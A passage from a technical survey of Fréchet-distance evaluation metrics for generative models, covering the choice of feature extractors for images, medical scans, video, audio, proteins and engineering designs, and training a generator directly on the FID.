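For any given extractor, the ordinary FD, the FD extrapolated to infinitely many images and the kernel distance behind the KID ranked the models in nearly the same order. Changing the extractor affected the rankings much more than changing the formula. A formula with better statistical guarantees can even do worse, as Stein and colleagues found with a fast approximation to the Wasserstein distance that projects features onto random lines. It needed fewer samples than the FD but correlated poorly with human judgments.

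### Copied training images

A generator that copies its training set gets an excellent FD with any feature extractor. If it outputs training images at random and the training set is also the reference set, the generated and reference features have the same mean and covariance, so the true FD is zero and only sampling error remains. The formula does not measure how close individual generated images are to individual training images.

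A generator that copied the training images perfectly would have a much lower FD than every model in the study, even with held-out photographs as the reference, because those photographs come from the same distribution as the training images. On DINOv2 features, the CIFAR-10 test images have an FD of about 1 from the training images after extrapolation to infinitely many samples, while the best generator in the study has 137.5.

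Since the winners under DINOv2 could have been copying, Stein and colleagues searched for copies directly in the pixels. For a generated image $x$, let $t$ be the nearest training image and $t_1, \dots, t_k$ the $k$ training images nearest to $t$. They computed

$$\frac{\|x-t\|}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|t-t_j\|} ,$$

and counted $x$ as a copy if the ratio was below a threshold. The denominator prevents false alarms for plain images, which lie close to many others anyway.

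Most of the CIFAR-10 models produced near-exact copies of training images, and the better models tended to copy more. The search found no conclusive pixel-level copies on the other three datasets. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's ImageNet images closely reconstructed a training image without matching its pixels. The search wasn't designed to find images that combine pieces of several training images, and its threshold needs tuning by hand for each dataset.

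Automatic measures of copying were unreliable. One of them, the $C_T$ score, compares how far generated images and test images lie from the training images, and strongly negative values are supposed to indicate copying. Stein and colleagues replaced the training set with test images that had not been used in training, and the score hardly changed. They then built a two-dimensional example with data in five clusters. A model that copied the data scored −25.3, but a model that produced only the five cluster centres scored −16.1, although it had copied nothing. Swapping the roles of the training and generated sets corrected this, giving −16.7 for the model that copied and −0.9 for the other.

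### CLIP with a kernel distance

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues at Google (2024) propose changing both the extractor and the formula. They argue that Inception represents the varied output of text-to-image models poorly, that its features aren't normally distributed, and that the FID needs too many samples.

For the second objection, they applied three standard tests of multivariate normality to the Inception features of COCO photographs, and all three rejected normality. This was expected, because the features are averages of values that can't be negative, so they can't be exactly normal, and with tens of thousands of images a test will detect even a slight departure. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, reply that non-normality alone doesn't undermine the FID, because the same formula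 is exact for other families of distributions with ellipsoidal contours. But such distributions are symmetric about their mean, and one of the three tests rejected normality because the features are skewed.

The FD compares only means and covariances, so it can miss other differences between distributions. *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* gives an artificial example. The reference is a two-dimensional normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The other distribution has four equally common clusters centred at $(\pm\lambda, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\lambda)$, each with variance $\tau^2$. The spread of the centres adds $\lambda^2/2$ to the variance in each direction. If $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 - \lambda^2/2$, the variance in each direction equals $\sigma^2$ and the FD is zero, even when the clusters are completely separate.

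The image experiments are more relevant to practice. In one, Jayasumana and colleagues encoded images as grids of discrete codes, replaced a growing share of the codes with random ones and decoded the result. The images got steadily worse, but the FID improved over the first few levels of damage. In another, they tracked the output of Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its pictures in steps. The pictures improved during the later steps while the FID got worse. Human raters also preferred the finished pictures to those from a version of Muse that stopped early, although stopping early gave a better FID.

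Their replacement, CMMD, takes features from CLIP and compares them with a kernel distance. It combines the same three averages as the KID, but measures the similarity of two feature vectors with

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) ,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the distance at which two images stop counting as similar. With this kernel, the true distance is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical, so it would detect the four clusters. Like the KID, its estimate has no bias from the number of samples. In the experiments with damaged and refined images, it moved in the right direction throughout.

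CMMD differs from the FID in both extractor and formula, so its success doesn't show which change was responsible. The missing comparisons are the Fréchet distance on CLIP features and the new kernel on Inception features. The results of Stein and colleagues suggest that most of the improvement came from CLIP, since changing the formula made little difference to their rankings. But they used the KID's cubic kernel, and they compared finished models rather than gradually damaging one set of images. The new kernel is also sensitive to $\sigma$, and a poor choice can greatly increase the number of images needed to detect a difference.

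### Extractors that duplicate one another

If no single extractor is adequate, one could use several, provided that they don't all measure the same thing. Yang and colleagues used representation similarity to choose such a group. They had already dropped the extractors whose Fréchet distance improved when they selected faces by Inception's class predictions. They then passed 10,000 ImageNet images through the remaining networks. For each network, the similarities between all pairs of images form a matrix. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two such matrices, $K$ and $L$:

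$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2} ,$$

where $H$ subtracts the averages. A value near 1 means that images which are close together for one network are also close together for the other, so one of the two is redundant. Six extractors remained: ConvNeXt, SwAV, RepVGG, and transformer versions of CLIP, MoCo and an image classifier.

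Passing these two filters doesn't guarantee agreement with people. The first filter removes extractors that respond to the same details as Inception, but an extractor without that fault can still have others. ConvNeXt and SwAV passed both filters but did poorly in the comparison by Stein and colleagues.

The two studies also disagree about StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN on ImageNet. StyleGAN-XL came out well ahead under all six extractors and in the photorealism ratings that Yang and colleagues collected from 100 people. In the larger study, the two models had nearly equal error rates, at 15.3% and 15.8%. Stein and colleagues criticise the smaller study because its participants had no practice and didn't know what the training images looked like.

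Yang and colleagues then replaced the Fréchet distance with CKA, partly because CKA's values have a fixed range. BigGAN's Fréchet distance was 238.78 with MoCo features and 3.35 with CLIP features, so an average of the two would depend almost entirely on MoCo. The meaning of CKA is less clear when it compares real images with generated ones than when it compares two networks that process the same images. The rows of the two networks' matrices correspond, but a real set and a generated set have no such natural pairing.

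### Medical images

*Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (Woodland, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that extractors trained on medical images were worse for evaluating generated medical images than an Inception network trained on everyday photographs, even though those photographs look little like X-rays.

Woodland and colleagues trained sixteen StyleGAN2 networks, four on each of four datasets: chest X-rays, liver CT scans, brain MRI and heart MRI. Within each dataset, the four networks differed in data augmentation, which alters the training images to compensate for a small dataset. Five specialists with medical degrees looked at 20 images per network, half of them real, and labelled each image as real or generated. The researchers computed Fréchet distances with seven extractors trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million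 CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

The problem is clearest with the liver scans. The distances in the table are relative to the distance between two random halves of the real data.

| Augmentation | Generated scans that specialists took for real | Inception trained on ImageNet, relative FD | Inception trained on RadImageNet, relative FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.48 | 3.67 |
| ADA | 24% | 1.24 | 1.89 |
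| APA | 10% | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| DiffAugment | 34% | 0.78 | 4.67 |

DiffAugment ranked first with the specialists and all seven ImageNet extractors, but last with the medical version of Inception. That version was trained on RadImageNet, which includes about 300,000 CT scans, so unfamiliarity with CT scans is unlikely to explain the result. On chest X-rays, the ImageNet extractors produced the same ranking of the four networks as three radiologists. The medical Inception ranked the network without augmentation first, although a radiologist had found obviously distorted anatomy in that network's images.

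The evidence is limited despite the number of networks tested. Each percentage in the table comes from only 50 answers, so 34% and 20% represent 17 and 10 answers. Woodland and colleagues describe the correlation between SwAV's distances and the specialists' ratings as significant, but its p-value of 0.064 is above their threshold of 0.05. The medical extractors weren't always wrong, since two of the four ranked DiffAugment first on chest X-rays. The study's best-supported result is that training an extractor on medical images doesn't by itself make it reliable. Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to detect disease focus on small regions and so evaluate the whole image poorly. They also warn against privately trained extractors, because a generator's developers can then influence the metric used to score it.

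The training task may have been the problem more than the training images. *M3-Score* uses RadioDINO, a transformer that learned from the same RadImageNet collection without labels. In a brain MRI test that changed only the features, RadioDINO separated real scans from generated ones with an AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.555 for Inception and 0.582 for CLIP, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With RadioDINO, changes inside a tumour moved the score 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as changes to equally large areas of healthy tissue. With Inception, the ratio was about 1.05.

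These results are good evidence that RadioDINO detects differences between real and generated scans, but they don't contradict Woodland and colleagues, who measured agreement with experts. A network could separate the two by a trace that no radiologist would notice or care about. *M3-Score* also reports that, with an MRI reference set, CMMD wrongly gave a set of CT images a better score than a weak MRI generator, while the FID ranked the two in the expected order.

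Wu and colleagues asked whether generated images with better metric scores are more useful for training. They generated retinal images, added them to the training data for other networks, and measured how well those networks performed on real test images. Their seven metrics included the FID, CMMD and the Fréchet distance on features from RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. In the first experiment, they used each of ten checkpoints of a StyleGAN3 network trained to generate images of eyes with glaucoma to supply extra examples for a glaucoma classifier.

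For all seven metrics, the classifier tended to get worse as the checkpoints' scores improved, with rank correlations of 0.64 for RETFound and 0.69 for the other six. Wu and colleagues had added 75,921 generated images of glaucoma to the 2,616 real ones in the training set, so the classifier learned the disease almost entirely from generated images. They suggest that reduced variety, too few difficult cases or wrong labels may explain the result, but they did not test these explanations.

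No metric correlated significantly with usefulness for two diffusion models, each run with seven different numbers of sampling steps. The correlations were weak but in the right direction. Seven settings are too few to rule out a correlation, because a rank correlation across seven points has to reach about 0.71 to be significant.

CMMD changes both the feature extractor and the distance formula used in the FID, and the same scores help to separate the effects of these changes. On the ten GAN checkpoints, the FID, the Fréchet distance on CLIP features and CMMD all gave the same order. For each diffusion model, switching from the FID to the Fréchet distance on CLIP features reversed one or two of the 21 possible pairs, and then switching to CMMD reversed three. Neither change affected the rankings much, and on these images changing the extractor had no more effect than changing the formula.

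### Features trained to ignore appearance

DINOv2 and CLIP may share a weakness with Inception that more training data would not remove. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that all three learned to recognise content, which requires a network to ignore differences in texture, sharpness and local detail. People notice these differences when they judge image quality.

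They treat the information in a feature vector as the sum of two parts: information about the image's content, and information about its appearance given that content. Training for recognition increases the first part and tends to reduce the second. Most extractors, including Inception, then lose more information by averaging over all positions in the image. A better distance formula doesn't help because it can't restore information the features have lost.

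The argument shows how an extractor could miss faults in appearance, but not how much existing extractors miss. Barely visible JPEG compression strongly affected the FID, so Inception does respond to appearance, and in that case too strongly. The results of Stein and colleagues are also mixed. MAE and data2vec agreed best with people's judgments of which of two distorted image patches was closer to the original. Both had learned to fill in missing parts, which fits the argument. But DINOv2, which had learned to give altered copies of an image similar features, ranked whole generators well on ImageNet and bedrooms.

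Jia and colleagues propose to use a network trained to reconstruct images, which has to keep appearance as well as content. It turns each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. Their Codebook Histogram Distance compares how often each code occurs in the real and generated sets, and how often pairs of codes occur side by side. If $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the shares of code $v$ in the two sets, the first part is

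$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v}-\sqrt{q_v}\right)^2} ,$$

which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no code in common. With a vocabulary of two codes, shares of 50% and 50% against 80% and 20% give about 0.23. This part ignores the order of the codes, much as averaging over positions does in other extractors, so only the pairs carry information about arrangement.

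When Jia and colleagues damaged 1,000 images in ten steps, by adding noise or shuffling blocks, the distance rose at every step. They also report that their code-based measures, which include a separate score for single images, agree with human ratings better than earlier metrics. One of their test collections has 210,000 images in 62 visual styles, from photographs to scientific diagrams. However, they had retrained the code network on a large and varied image collection, so the wider training data may account for some of the improvement.

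## Fields with no agreed feature extractor

Researchers who generate images disagree about the best feature extractor, but they share a default, the Inception network, which anyone can download and use to report an FID. Researchers who generate robot bodies or new materials have no such default, because a design in those fields is usually a list of numbers whose meaning changes from task to task.

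### Scoring designs with a reward predictor

Beckham and colleagues studied offline model-based optimisation, which aims to propose designs with a high reward, such as a robot body that moves well, from a fixed set of designs whose rewards are known. New measurements are too costly, slow or dangerous to make while building the model.

The model should generate better designs than those in its training data, so a reward threshold splits each collection in two. A diffusion model trains on the designs below the threshold, and the better designs above it form the validation set. After training, the model generates designs targeting the rewards in the validation set.

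| Dataset | What the numbers describe | Numbers per design | Training designs | Best training reward | Best generated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Morphology | Body of a walking robot | 60 | 10,004 | 0.565 | 0.954 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | Body of another walking robot | 56 | 10,004 | 0.884 | 0.972 |
| Superconductor | A superconducting material | 86 | 17,014 | 0.400 | 0.645 |
| Hopper | Weights of a network that controls a robot | 5,126 | 1,600 | 0.272 | 0.143 |

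The rewards run from 0 for the worst design in the full collection to 1 for the best. The last column shows averages over six runs for models with classifier-free guidance.

The natural way to choose among such models would be to compare the likelihood of the validation designs given their rewards, but this is intractable for guided diffusion models, and the usual bound does not take the reward into account. A model could do well on that bound by assigning the validation designs a high unconditional likelihood, even if it would never generate them when conditioned on their rewards.

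To compute the FD instead, Beckham and colleagues took features from their own reward predictor, a network with four hidden layers that they trained on the training and validation designs together. They passed the validation designs and an equal number of generated designs through it, then computed the FD between the two sets of values from one hidden layer. A layer that helps to predict reward should respond to the properties of a design that matter for the task.

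They compared the FD with four other validation metrics:

- the average predicted reward of the 128 generated designs that the predictor rates highest;
- agreement, the mean squared difference between the reward they asked for and the reward the predictor gives the resulting design;
- the sum of density and coverage, on the same hidden layer as the FD;
- the error the model makes in removing noise from validation designs when it knows their rewards, which needs no predictor but suits only classifier-free guidance.

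They then trained many models with different settings and correlated each metric with the true reward of the 128 designs the predictor had picked. Simulators supplied the true rewards, except for the superconductors, where a separate model trained on all the data estimated them in place of laboratory measurements.

Four of the seven comparisons used classifier-free guidance and three used classifier guidance. Agreement had the strongest correlation in three comparisons, the FD in two, and predicted reward and the denoising error in one each. Density plus coverage did not have the strongest correlation in any. The FD did best with classifier guidance, where it and agreement were the most promising metrics.

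Agreement won three times and the FD twice, which is too small a difference to rank agreement higher. The more interesting result is that both won more often than predicted reward, the obvious choice. A generator can produce designs that the predictor badly overrates, so a high predicted reward may only reflect the predictor's errors. The FD compares generated designs with real high-reward designs, so pushing the predictions ever higher doesn't improve it.

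The FD still depends on the same predictor. Beckham and colleagues suspect that the predictor was too poor to be useful on Hopper, where each design contains more numbers than there are designs in the collection. The denoising error, the only metric that doesn't use the predictor, ranked first there.

They also repeat the caution that the FD may favour coverage over quality. That could matter more in engineering design than for images, because an engineer may need only one excellent design. A model that produced a narrow group of excellent designs might get a poor FD for missing the rest of the validation set.

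### Why scores from two extractors don't compare

Beckham and colleagues warn that results from different papers are difficult to compare unless the papers use the same feature extractor. A difference in the scale of the features is enough to cause this problem on its own.

Suppose a hidden layer has a single feature, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on real designs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5 on generated ones. The FD is (3 − 2)² + (1.5 − 1)² = 1.25. A second laboratory's network computes the same feature but doubles every value. The means are now 4 and 6 and the standard deviations 2 and 3, so the FD is (6 − 4)² + (3 − 2)² = 5, four times as large for the same designs.

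The same holds for any number of features. Doubling every feature value doubles the difference between the means, which quadruples its square. It also quadruples both covariance matrices, and therefore the matrix square root of their product.

The two networks can predict reward equally well. In a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero, doubling the values in a hidden layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves every prediction the same. Training for accurate predictions therefore doesn't determine the scale of the features.

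Rescaling only some features can change the ranking of models. Suppose model A misses the mean of the first feature by 2, model B misses the mean of the second by 3, and everything else matches. Model A then ranks first, with an FD of 4 against 9. Doubling the first feature and halving the weight applied to it changes the scores to 16 and 9, so model B ranks first. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation on the reference set would remove this dependence on units, but different networks would still respond to different properties of a design.

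In practice, scales differ by much more than a factor of two. Lee and Kim report a distance of about 2.87 million for a protein generator, measured on protein features, and an FID of 14.6 for their image generator. Because the two distances are measured on different features, they don't show which generator is better.

### Video and the action-recognition network

Video has had a default extractor since Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues introduced the Fréchet video distance (FVD) in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018). They used I3D, a version of the Inception network extended to sequences of frames and trained to recognise human actions in YouTube clips from the Kinetics dataset. They considered four sets of features, taken from the class scores and the last pooling layer of two networks, one trained on 400 kinds of action and the other on 600.

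Researchers compared candidate feature extractors for video by damaging real videos at up to six strengths. Some of the damage affected single frames, such as blur and black rectangles, and some affected the sequence of frames, such as swapping frames or splicing together clips from different videos. The class scores of a network trained to recognize 400 actions were among the features whose Fréchet distance rose most reliably with the damage, and they became the standard choice.

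However, an action-recognition network may not need to follow movement. A saxophone appears in only one Kinetics class, so the network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the instrument alone. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, tested whether the FVD has the same weakness. They damaged the same real clips in two ways. The first applied the same blur or elastic warp to every frame of a clip. The second applied a different random blur or warp of equal strength to each frame, which made the video flicker. Single frames were equally bad in both versions, and the FIDs of the two versions differed by about 1% at most.

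The table gives their results for UCF-101, a collection of videos of human actions. VideoMAE-v2 is a network that learned, without labels, to fill in hidden parts of a video. Some versions were trained further on labelled clips.

| Feature extractor | Steady blur, FD | Flickering blur, FD | Increase, blur | Increase, warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D (the usual FVD) | 1460 | 1705 | 17% | 73% |
| VideoMAE-v2, further trained on Kinetics actions | 121 | 148 | 22% | 93% |
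| VideoMAE-v2, further trained on Something-Something-v2 | 277 | 868 | 213% | 435% |
| VideoMAE-v2, no further training | 18 | 39 | 114% | 641% |

The second column also illustrates the scaling problem, since the same clips score 1460, 121, 277 or 18 depending on the network.

Ge and colleagues conclude that the FVD is highly insensitive to motion quality. Across their six datasets, flickering blur raised the FVD by only 4% to 36%, but a flickering warp raised it by 51% to 124%, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. There is also no correct percentage by which the distance should rise, so the larger increases with VideoMAE-v2 don't by themselves make it the better extractor.

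Cases in which worse videos get a better (lower) FVD are stronger evidence. A set of steadily warped clips had an FVD of 317, while clips with slightly weaker warps that changed from frame to frame had 311, despite their obvious flicker. A version of the video generator StyleGAN-V whose motion visibly collapsed into repeated patterns had an FVD of 173 over 128 frames, compared with 191 for the normal version. Features from the version of VideoMAE-v2 trained on Something-Something-v2 gave the correct order, with 617 for the collapsed version and 333 for the normal one.

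Ge and colleagues also removed all motion from 16,384 generated videos by replacing each with 16 copies of its first frame. They then selected 2,048 of these frozen videos to lower the FVD, using the weighting method that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had applied to faces. For the generator DIGAN, trained on time-lapse videos of the sky, the selected frozen videos had an FVD of 116, while its moving videos had 157. On human actions, the frozen videos had the higher FVD, 716 against 562, so the FVD does respond to the absence of movement there. Removing motion may affect the FVD less for skies because they change slowly and I3D was trained on videos of people.

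The training task seems to matter more than the type of network. Ge and colleagues compared two transformers trained on Kinetics. TimeSformer learned from action labels, while the first VideoMAE also learned to fill in hidden parts of the video. On UCF-101, the flickering warp raised the distance by 20% with TimeSformer and by 151% with VideoMAE. The labels also matter, since VideoMAE-v2 stayed far more sensitive after further training on Something-Something-v2 than after training on Kinetics. Something-Something-v2 shows people handling everyday objects, and its classes look alike and differ mainly in movement.

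To locate the difference, Lee and Kim used their directional version of the FD, which measures how much each direction in feature space contributes to the distance. They rebuilt the two damaged sets and found the ten directions along which steady blur moved the features most, and the ten along which the added flicker moved them most. With I3D, the blur directions account for 66% of the distance between the flickering and real clips, and the flicker directions for 27%. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares are 18% and 61%. The two groups of directions overlap, so part of the distance is counted in both shares.

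They found a weaker version of the same pattern in videos from ModelScope, a text-to-video model. With I3D, the blur directions account for 29% of these videos' distance from real clips and the flicker directions for 15%. With VideoMAE-v2, each accounts for just under 10%. For either network and either kind of damage, the two groups together account for at most 38% of the distance, so most of the difference from real video lies in other directions.

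In *Beyond FVD*, Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024) blurred real clips slightly, varying the strength between frames, and the FVD improved from 64.7 to 60.4. The distance also improved with features from a VideoMAE-v2 network that had no further training. They recommend V-JEPA, a network that learned to predict the features, not the pixels, of hidden parts of a video. Twenty people rated pairs of damaged clips, and distances on V-JEPA features matched their ratings better than distances on I3D or VideoMAE features did, almost regardless of the distance formula.

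That survey is limited evidence about generators because it used real clips with four kinds of damage, and its raters agreed with one another only 54% of the time on videos of the sky. Sample size is a more practical reason for a change. JEDi, a metric from Luo and colleagues that combines V-JEPA features with a kernel distance, settled to within 5% of its final value after 700 clips from UCF-101, while the FVD needed 4,350.

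*Fréchet Video Motion Distance* (2024) keeps the Fréchet formula but builds its features from the movement of points tracked through the video. The metric can therefore complement the FVD, but it can't replace a measure of how the frames look.

### Sound and the type of recording

The Fréchet audio distance (FAD) began as a way to test software that cleans up music. In *Fréchet Audio Distance*, Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018) distorted recordings in many ways and compared several metrics with human judgements. The FAD correlated with those judgements at 0.52, compared with 0.39 for the signal-to-distortion ratio, a standard measure that compares a processed recording directly with the clean original. Unlike that ratio, the FAD does not need the clean original.

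The Fréchet Audio Distance takes its features from VGGish, an image-style network trained on spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Researchers later used the same features for a different task, judging music generators. Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, found that too few samples, unsuitable features or a poor set of reference recordings could spoil the score. To correct for sample size, they extrapolated the score to infinitely many samples, as Chong and Forsyth had done for images. They also used a listening test to find features and reference sets that gave scores in agreement with listeners' judgments.

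Gui and colleagues also computed a FAD for individual songs. A song contains many short stretches of sound, each with its own feature vector, so it has its own mean and covariance, whereas a single picture has no FID. They suggest using these scores to find outliers in a generator's output.

The original VGGish features did very badly on environmental sounds. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared distances from five families of extractors with listeners' ratings of sound quality and of how well each sound fitted what it was meant to be. VGGish had a correlation below 0.1, while the best extractor, from a family called PANNs that suits everyday sounds, had a rank correlation above 0.5. This doesn't contradict the 0.52 that Kilgour and colleagues found, because they tested distorted music, but a good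 result on one type of sound is weak support for using the same features on another.

*Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) tests features from neural audio codecs, networks that compress a recording and then rebuild it, similar to the kind Jia and colleagues chose for images. Features from DAC, a high-fidelity codec, matched listeners' judgments better than features from a lower-fidelity codec. The FAD also matched them better than a kernel distance did. JEDi and CMMD replace the Fréchet formula with a kernel distance, but this result suggests that the same change may not help with sound.

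### Proteins and the missing beta sheets

People can't judge a generated protein directly, as they can a video or a song. The usual test is designability. The generator proposes a backbone, which is the folded main chain without its side groups. One program then designs an amino-acid sequence for the backbone, and another predicts how that sequence would fold. The backbone passes if the predicted structure matches it to within 2 ångströms.

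A generator can have excellent designability with very little variety if it makes almost nothing but alpha helices. These regular spirals depend mostly on bonds between nearby parts of the chain. Beta sheets are harder to get right because they join strands that may lie far apart along the chain.

Faltings and colleagues proposed Protein FID in 2025 to detect this kind of collapse. As Lee and Kim describe it, the calculation has four steps:

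1. Pass each structure through the structure encoder of ESM3, a large protein model, which gives a vector for every amino acid in the chain.
2. Average these vectors over the chain to get 1,536 features.
3. Pool the real and generated structures, and reduce the features to the 32 directions in which the pooled set varies most.
4. Compute the FD between the real and generated sets in those 32 dimensions.

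The reduction is necessary because the sets are small, with 4,943 real structures and 467 generated ones, and the covariances of the full features are nearly degenerate. But it also makes the feature space depend on the generator, so two generators get slightly different sets of 32 directions even with the same network. For La-Proteina, the generator that Lee and Kim tested, the reduction lowered the distance moderately, from 3.40 million to 2.87 million.

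Faltings and colleagues examined which generated structures contributed most to the distance. Large bundles of helices stood out, so they attributed the gap partly to missing beta sheets. La-Proteina's output seems to fit that explanation well. Its structures are 71% helix and 5% beta strand, and 58% of them contain no beta sheet.

Lee and Kim nevertheless found that the direction from mainly helical to mainly beta proteins accounts for only 5.5% of Protein FID. Another direction accounts for 66%, and along it the average generated structure lies 3.2 standard deviations from the average real one. They call this direction structural regularity, because structures at the generated end have few coils, the irregular stretches between helices and sheets. Another 14% comes from a direction related to backbone spacing and clashes between atoms. Along that direction the generated and real averages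 agree, but the generated structures have only a twentieth of the variance of real ones.

The two explanations can be reconciled because they address different questions. Faltings and colleagues asked which structures raise the distance, and Lee and Kim asked in which direction those structures differ from real ones. For example, a bundle of helices can contribute heavily to the distance mainly because it is too regular.

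The 5.5% figure is also better supported than the label "structural regularity". The direction for coil content alone has an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the dominant direction, and reaching 0.72 takes a weighted sum of several properties. Helix and coil content are almost exact opposites in these features, so the fit can shift weight from one to the other. The result comes from a single generator. Still, a high Protein FID doesn't necessarily mean that adding beta sheets would lower it.

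### How a default takes hold

In video, researchers mostly followed precedent when choosing a feature extractor. *Transformation-based Adversarial Video Prediction on Large-Scale Data* (2020) adopted the I3D class scores "for ease of comparison with prior work". That is a sensible reason, since even a flawed score allows comparisons if everyone computes it the same way.

Papers still report the FVD, but they no longer all compute it on the same features. *WorldForge V2* (2026) uses 1,024 features from I3D's pooling layer instead of the 400 class scores, and *InstructAV2AV* (2026) uses VideoMAE features. These are three different feature spaces, so FVDs computed in them are not directly comparable. Other papers report a second metric alongside the FVD. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025) adds JEDi, and *GibbsLens* (2026) adds a motion distance. This seems better, because it allows comparison with older results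 and adds a check on movement.

Even with a shared extractor, scores aren't comparable if the samples differ. *Ctrl-Crash* compares 200 generated videos with their 200 real counterparts for some methods, and 2,000 generated videos with 500 random real ones for another. With so few videos, sampling error can make up a large part of the FVD, and that error differs between the two set-ups.

Audio researchers have moved away from VGGish, their first default, but have not agreed on a replacement. *DITTO* (2024), a method for controlling music generators, uses features from CLAP, a network trained on pairs of sounds and captions, and cites Gui and colleagues on the poor agreement between VGGish and listeners. *Accompaniment Prompt Adherence* (2025) still describes VGGish as the typical choice, but notes that CLAP works better for music. The best features for environmental sounds came from PANNs,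 so a single default for all sound may be the wrong goal.

Researchers could agree on a standard version of Protein FID more quickly, because Faltings and colleagues released the features of their real structures along with the code. A shared file of statistics helped to standardise the FID on ImageNet in much the same way. Using the same features makes scores comparable, though those features may not suit every question about a protein.

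Engineering design as a whole can't follow any of these routes. A robot body described by 60 numbers and a material described by 86 can't go through the same network, so each dataset needs its own extractor. The maintainers of a benchmark could publish one for each dataset. Design Bench, the source of all four datasets in the offline design study, already distributes a random forest that stands in for the true reward of superconductors. A random forest is a collection of decision trees and has no hidden layer to supply features, so the maintainers would have to release a trained neural network as well. They would also need to test the network against true rewards, because training on data from the same field doesn't guarantee a good extractor. On medical scans, extractors trained on scans did worse than Inception.

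## Training image generators directly on the Fréchet distance

Researchers have mostly used the Fréchet distance (FD) to evaluate generators trained on other objectives. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (April 2026), Yang, Geng and colleagues trained a generator directly on the FD. They started with pMF-B, a published model that turns noise into a 256-pixel ImageNet picture in a single step, and continued its training with the FD on Inception features (FID) as the only loss. Its FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81.

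### Why one batch is too small

Training a network requires a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The FD's formula is differentiable, so this gradient can be computed, but a reliable FID takes around 50,000 images. A training step usually handles only 64 to 1,024, because the program has to keep the intermediate results for every image in memory until it has computed the gradient.

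A single batch is a poor substitute for the larger set. Small samples bias the estimated distance upward, but less so when the generator's images vary less, so minimising the single-batch estimate pushes the generator towards less varied images. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B this way, its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

### A large pool and a small batch

The solution is to estimate the FD from a large pool of recent images and pass gradients only through the newest ones. Differentiating the formula shows why this can work. Let $f_i$ be the features of one of $N$ generated images, and let $T$ be the optimal transport map, here from the generated Gaussian fit to the real one. Then

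$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial f_i} = \frac{2}{N}\left(f_i - T(f_i)\right) ,$$

so each training step pushes an image's features towards the point where the map sends them. Suppose one feature has mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on generated images, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on real ones. The map is $T(f) = (f-3)/2$. Training pushes an image with value 5 towards 1, and an image with value 1 towards −1. Finding $T$ takes a large population, but once it is known, each image can move separately.

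Yang and colleagues call the method FD-loss. One version keeps a queue of features:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real features once, from the whole training set. Training uses no real images after this.
2. Fill the queue with the features of, say, 50,000 images from the untouched generator.
3. Generate a batch of 1,024 images, add their features to the queue and drop the oldest 1,024.
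4. Compute the FD between the whole queue and the real statistics. Treat the older features as constants, and update the generator using the gradient through the current batch.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The other version stores no individual features. It keeps a moving average of the mean $\mu$ and of the second moment $M$, the average of $ff^{\top}$, and updates both with each batch:

$$\mu \leftarrow \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M \leftarrow \beta M + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \Sigma = M - \mu\mu^{\top} .$$

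The closer $\beta$ is to 1, the longer old batches keep their influence.

| Source of the generated statistics | FID of pMF-B after training |
|---|---|
| Current batch only | 3.84 |
| Queue of 5,000 images | 1.05 |
| Queue of 50,000 images | 0.89 |
| Queue of 500,000 images | 1.22 |
| Moving average, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.98 |
| Moving average, $\beta = 0.999$ | 0.81 |
| Moving average, $\beta = 0.9999$ | 0.98 |

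Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result of the longest queue to stale features, which come from earlier versions of the generator. Age can't be the whole explanation, because the features in that queue are about 240 training steps old on average, whereas the contributions to the best moving average are about 1,000 steps old.

### Scores relative to real photographs

To find out whether the gain extended beyond Inception, Yang and colleagues needed to combine distances from several extractors whose scales differ enormously. The 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which generators don't train on, have an FD from the training set of 56.87 on ConvNeXt features and 0.04 on MAE features. The normalised ratio FDr divides by that value:

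$$\mathrm{FDr} = \frac{\mathrm{FD}(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}(\text{validation},\ \text{training})} .$$

Real validation images have an FDr of exactly 1 with every extractor. On CLIP features, pMF-B starts with an FD of 130.59 and the validation images have an FD of 5.60, so its initial FDr is 23.3. Because the FD is a squared distance, an FDr of 4 means that the generated images are twice as far from the training set as the validation images are.

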